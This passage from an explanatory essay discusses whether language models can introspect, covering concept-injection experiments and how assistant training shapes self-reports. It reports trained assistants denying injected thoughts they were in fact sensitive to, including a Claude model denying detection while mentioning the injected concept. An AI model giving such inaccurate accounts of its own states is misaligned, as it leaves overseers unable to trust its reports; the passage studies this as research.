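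Singh and colleagues doubt that these reports are specifically about activations. They added trials in which they injected nothing and instead wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a concept. Two models that had passed the original test often reported an injection in these trials too. Even when the models could choose "the text was manipulated" as an answer, they couldn't reliably distinguish the two kinds of interference.

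A report of belief has to get the content right. If Nora's assistant could detect only that something odd was happening inside it, it couldn't report whether it believed foxgloves were poisonous or harmless. The injection experiments show that a model's activations can influence what it reports about itself. Singh and colleagues would call this introspection only if there were also evidence that the model represents its own states as such. The reports could be useful evidence without meeting that standard, just as a thermometer is useful without representing itself. But a thermometer's readings have to follow the temperature much more closely than these reports follow the injected concept.

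### How training shapes what models say about themselves

Developers shape much of how an assistant talks about itself by choosing which replies to reward. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) shows how much this training affects results on the injection test. Before its training as an assistant, Google's Gemma 3 27B claimed to detect an injected thought about 40 per cent of the time, whether or not one had been injected. The trained assistant gave no false alarms, but at one injection strength it detected only 10.8 per cent of the injections.

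The researchers suspected that the assistant had learned to deny having thoughts. When they removed the pattern of activations that leads it to refuse requests, its detection rate rose to 63.8 per cent, with false alarms in 7.3 per cent of control trials. The assistant was therefore more sensitive to injections than its denials had suggested. In one of Lindsey's trials, a Claude model denied detecting anything just after he injected "ocean", then added that the ocean remained calm and undisturbed.

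Training can also produce positive reports. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) describes a small model that learned to report injected thoughts and correctly named one, "volcano", that wasn't used in its training. A developer could also reward a model for sounding thoughtful about its beliefs without checking whether its statements were accurate.

A modest reply, such as "I'm a language model and don't have beliefs", may reflect what raters preferred during training, and so may a fluent account of deeply held convictions. To find out whether a report reflects more than training in self-description, researchers could change how firmly a model holds a claim and see whether its report changes. For example, they could take two copies of one assistant, train the first on documents about baking cakes at 450°F, and give the second the same claim in a prompt. The first copy should defend the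 claim more stubbornly when challenged. If both copies had described their confidence in the same words beforehand, researchers could learn very little from those words about what either copy believed.
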